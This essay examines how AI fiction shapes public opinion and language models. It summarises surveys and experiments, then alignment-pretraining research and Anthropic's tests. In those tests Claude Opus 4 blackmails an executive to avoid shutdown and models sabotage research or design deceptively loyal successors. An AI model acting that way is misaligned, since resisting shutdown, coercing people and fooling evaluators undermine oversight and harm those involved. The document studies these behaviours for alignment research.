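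AM tortures its prisoners because it hates humanity, but the usual argument that AI is dangerous requires only a machine with different goals from ours and enough power to achieve them. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) calls HAL malign, as many people remember it, though Clarke's explanation involves no malice. The journalist Kelsey Piper rejects the comparison with *The Terminator* and prefers one with Philip Morris, the cigarette company. In *Followup on Terminator*, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum disagrees because he worries most about threats to human existence. Both comparisons are partly right, since a cigarette company can do enormous harm without hating its customers but can't take over the world.

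The sudden awakening doesn't match Good's intelligence explosion either. Hamilton's metal brain becomes conscious and wants to rule. Good's explosion could also be fast, but it consists of design work. In 1970 he even imagined machines without consciousness replacing humanity. He thought such a world would be pointless, though no worse than some human societies.

Most stories also assume that engineers choose a machine's purpose and write it down. But Good expected his machine to learn from rewards and punishments, and Wiener saw that a machine which learns from a scoring system may learn only to score well. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, argued in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like* that machine learning favours goals people can measure over the ones they care about. He added that training might also produce systems that perform well only as a way of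 gaining influence. His reasons for worrying are much closer to Wiener's warning about scoring than to anything in *The Terminator*. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's systems, has warned publicly since 2023 that machines may become cleverer than people and take control. Other researchers disagree with both men.

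## Tests of whether such stories change people and AI systems, 2016 to 2026

Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that films distort how people think about AI, but he had no data on how films affect beliefs. Researchers have since collected some, mostly through surveys. Surveys can show that people who watch a lot of science fiction hold different opinions from people who don't, but not that the films caused the difference, since people who already distrust machines may be more inclined to watch *The Terminator*. Randomized experiments avoid this problem, but there have been fewer of them. Researchers have also begun running controlled tests on AI models.

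### Which films people know and what worries them

In February 2016, CBS News asked 1,021 American adults by telephone which film on a list was the best about artificial intelligence (*60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll*, 2016). *I, Robot* won with 27%, followed by *The Terminator* with 18%, and about one person in five had seen none of the films listed. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites the poll as evidence of how widely people have seen such films. The poll supports this for the list as a whole, but it doesn't show how many people had seen any particular film.

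In the same poll, 30% said artificial intelligence was a greater threat to humanity than human intelligence, and 68% wanted an off button on every AI device. Another 15% thought the button would be pointless because the devices would turn themselves back on. CBS didn't report whether people who had seen the films answered differently, so the poll can't show even a correlation between seeing them and holding these views.

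In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people online, weighted to represent the United Kingdom. They showed those who had heard of AI eight claims about what it might do, drawn from common hopes and fears in English-language stories. People said whether they had come across each claim in the media or in conversation, how they felt about it, and how likely they thought it was. In the table, "concerned" means a score of 1 to 3 on a ten-point scale from concerned to excited, and "likely" means a likelihood rating of 8 to 10.

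| What AI might do | Had heard the claim | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make people over-reliant on machines and replace the need for humans | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Make computers more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Please us so well that we prefer it to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
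| Improve medicine so much that we could live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| Make our bodies more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

The best-known claim, which was also one of the two that worried people most, is close to what Butler and Forster wrote about. Most respondents had probably read neither writer, and they may have been thinking about their jobs, which are also part of that claim. The claim about more powerful computers is milder than the plots it represents because it leaves out rebellion and harm.

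Across these eight claims, how many people had heard a claim was almost unrelated to how many it worried. Only 20% had heard that people might come to prefer AI to human company, but it worried as many people as the best-known claim did. One might expect a stronger relationship if stories caused the worry, but this is weak evidence that they didn't, because the survey asked about media and conversation in general. When 622 people described AI in their own words, as if to a friend, 156 mentioned robots but only 14 mentioned fiction, and every work they named was a film or television series.

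### Following the same people for six months

For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues interviewed a representative sample of 1,936 Americans in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. They asked how often people watched science fiction, and whether they supported developing AI, funding research on it or banning it. The second round let the researchers check whether viewing habits in March predicted a change of opinion by the autumn.

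Viewers of science fiction were no more likely than others to describe AI as a danger that might get out of control. News about technology mattered more. People who followed it nearly every day became more favourable to AI than people who rarely did, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. News coverage over the same months was more often positive than negative.

The effect of watching science fiction depended on people's other habits. Frequent viewers who also followed technology news tended to become more favourable, while those who often talked about technology with friends and family tended to become less favourable. These effects were small. Even together with the combined effect of news and talk, they explained less than 1% of the variation in people's later attitudes. The researchers asked about science fiction in general, which includes helpful robots as well as murderous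 ones, so opposite effects could have cancelled out.

### Experiments with names and pictures

Critics of the campaign to ban autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, say that campaigners frighten the public by calling the weapons "killer robots". The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this complaint in a 2018 study, which they describe on the website Good Authority. They surveyed 1,000 Americans and varied whether the questions used that name. They also asked which science fiction films and series people had seen. Half the sample got this question before the ones about weapons, and so had just been reminded of the films, while the other half got it afterwards.

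Neither the name nor the reminder of the films had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Carpenter had similarly found in an earlier survey that support for a ban didn't depend on whether the question named the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots or described it neutrally. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed the weapons more, and the most devoted viewers opposed them even more strongly if they had just been reminded of the films.

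The first part of that finding is a correlation, because nobody assigned people to years of watching films. The reminder was assigned at random, so it may have changed the fans' answers. But researchers who look at enough subgroups will eventually find an effect by chance, so I'd want a second study before relying on this one.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment within a national online survey. Some people read a text presenting AI as progress, others read one presenting it as a danger out of control, and some also saw pictures. According to Brewer and colleagues' summary, support for AI was highest among people who had the hopeful text with pictures of benign robots, and lowest among those who had the alarming text with pictures of menacing machines, such as Skynet from the *Terminator* films. Because the researchers chose who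 saw what, the difference is good evidence that the material affected people's opinions. But seeing a picture beside a paragraph is very different from watching a film, and opinions given in the same survey may fade within days.

Fiction may affect people's politics more than their view of machines. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (*Perspectives on Politics*, 2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but didn't reduce their trust in politics. The experiments tested dystopian fiction in general, so they only indirectly support McBryde's worry that some people may take the Butlerian Jihad as permission for violence.

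### Easier to imagine than to believe

For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. None were studying science or technology. Each student described a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely, and separately said what they thought would probably happen.

The students easily described bad futures, including uprisings, machine dictatorships and people becoming unnecessary. One answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were mostly vague, or resembled the present with better household appliances. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight said it hadn't influenced them, but seven of those eight had referred to it. Some knew the plots only from jokes and conversation.

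But few of them believed the plots. Most thought the films exaggerated a real problem, and they put the worst outcomes one or two centuries away. A few had reacted against the films' pessimism and become more optimistic about AI. The students interviewed after ChatGPT's release relied less on films and more on their own experience of using AI, but other differences between the two groups of students may have contributed.

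Fifty out of 60 is far above the 2% who mentioned fiction in the British survey, or the 11% who did in the American one when asked what first came to mind about AI. Much of the gap probably comes from the method, since someone with half an hour to describe a terrible future has more reason to mention a film than someone typing a one-line definition. The Budapest sample is also small and young. Still, the interviews suggest that attitude surveys could miss an effect of fiction, because a story can give someone their only detailed picture of the future without convincing them that it will happen.

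None of these studies isolates works made before 1970, which appear only when people choose or name them. *Metropolis* (1927) got 2% in the CBS poll. Ten of the 1,936 Americans in the 2020 survey named HAL or *2001*, compared with 35 who named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Five named *Star Trek*, which could mean the 1960s series or any of its successors.

### How a model might learn from HAL

During pretraining, the first stage of its training, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. That text includes novels, film reviews, jokes about HAL and research papers on how AI might go wrong. From this text, a model can learn what a character called "an AI" tends to do, and its developers then tell it that it is an AI.

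Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that models trained on text about AIs behaving badly learn to behave that way. A model could learn this without believing the stories or wanting anything. If most AIs in the text resist being switched off, resistance is a good prediction of what an AI character will do next. Unlike these models, the students in Budapest were never asked to play the machine, and they could say that *The Matrix* was only a film.

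Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the hypothesis by training four models from scratch. Each was small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, along with text about evil non-human minds, and they give HAL as an example of what was removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

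The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one, the model has to design its own successor, and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the model's own values while fooling the evaluators. The misalignment score is the percentage of questions on which a model picks the bad action. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

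| Training text | Score on questions the documents covered | Score on the other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had a much larger effect, and it carried over to situations they hadn't covered. The documents about bad behaviour raised the score by six points on the questions they covered and not at all on the others. A model that answered at random would score 50%, so a model with no strong tendency either way could score 45% or 51%, but not 9%.

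All four models then went through the same further training, including about two million example conversations. Afterwards, when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the bad action 34% of the time and the model trained on documents about good AIs 9%, a gap of 25 points, down from 36. The model trained on documents about bad AIs now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. When they added the documents about bad AIs near the end of pretraining instead, the harm lasted.

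These results support the hypothesis but provide little evidence about the effect of novels. The added documents included science fiction passages and film plots, but also research papers, news articles and lecture transcripts, and nobody tested the fiction separately. There were nearly 2,800 documents of each kind for each question covered, far more exposure than any real story could provide. The filter removed factual writing about AI as well as stories about HAL. The researchers had the resources for only one training run per model, so they couldn't measure how much the scores vary by chance. A model that picks the right action from a pair may also act differently when it has tools and a long task to finish.

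### Claude and the blackmail test

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has blamed fiction for one of them using blackmail in tests. In these tests, which Anthropic published in 2025, an AI reads an invented company's email. In the version that The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes, the AI discovers that an invented executive called Kyle Johnson is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of trials.

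In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause and concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, which didn't prepare it to act on its own with tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on expectations about AI behavior from pretraining. They wrote that it had "most likely learned these expectations for AIs through science fiction stories".

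In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The safety training seems to have been partly specific to the character of Claude, and to have changed the model's idea of other AIs less.

The researchers then had a model write stories about AIs that follow the principles Anthropic sets out for Claude, and trained other models on them. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations in which the AI stayed calm and set reasonable limits. Training on a large set of documents about Claude's principles, with an emphasis on such stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 of the stories to the other documents, a comparison that better shows the stories' own effect, reduced bad behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. In separate runs,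 the benefit of training on documents about the principles persisted after later reinforcement learning.

This shows that fiction can improve a model's behaviour, but not that science fiction caused the bad behaviour, since good stories might have helped whatever the cause. A model could have learned blackmail from human characters in crime novels, and nobody retrained Claude without the science fiction to see whether the blackmail stopped. Training without stories also worked. About three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of conversations in which the assistant advised people facing ethical dilemmas reduced the average rate of bad behaviour on three such tests from 22% to about 1%.

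Anthropic's public statements differ in how much of the behaviour they attribute to fiction. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company attributing it to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Internet text includes forum arguments and safety research as well as stories. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account for the public, gives the best-supported version, saying only that the behaviour came from the pretrained model and that later training failed to discourage it.

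According to the same account, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues add that Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were trained on scenarios much like the test, and that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models did. A perfect score is therefore less reassuring for those two models than for models not trained on similar scenarios.

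The effects of training on documents can also fade. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 documents linking AI with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of moral reasoning about animals, against 40% for a model trained on questions and answers. The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. Tice and colleagues had used roughly a thousand times as much text, which may be why their effect lasted.

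### Whether to remove the stories

If text about bad AIs makes models worse, the obvious remedy is to leave it out of the training data. The best evidence for this is the filtered model, whose score fell by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other without any new documents. It also did about as well as the ordinary model on general tests of ability.

Tice and colleagues nevertheless prefer adding good examples, which lowered the score much further. Filtering as well brought little extra benefit. Many of the good documents show an AI considering the harmful action and explaining why it rejects it, whereas the filtered model had been trained on almost nothing about such choices. The researchers compare this with studies in which models trained on some toxic text were easier to make safe, apparently because they had learned to recognize it. Adding documents is also cheaper, because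 most of the benefit came from adding them during the last tenth of pretraining, so a developer needn't start again. However, scores on the general tests fell by two to four percentage points.

The filter in this experiment flagged over 9% of the pretraining documents as harmful. A filter that broad would probably remove Wiener's warnings and reviews of *2001* along with the stories, and a model trained without these texts would have less information about how machines can go wrong.

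Tice and colleagues still see a use for narrower filters. A detailed description of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model detect when it is being monitored, and adding stories about well-behaved AIs, however many, would not remove that ability. They suggest removing such material, adding good examples, and giving the remaining accounts of bad behaviour context that shows what is wrong with it.
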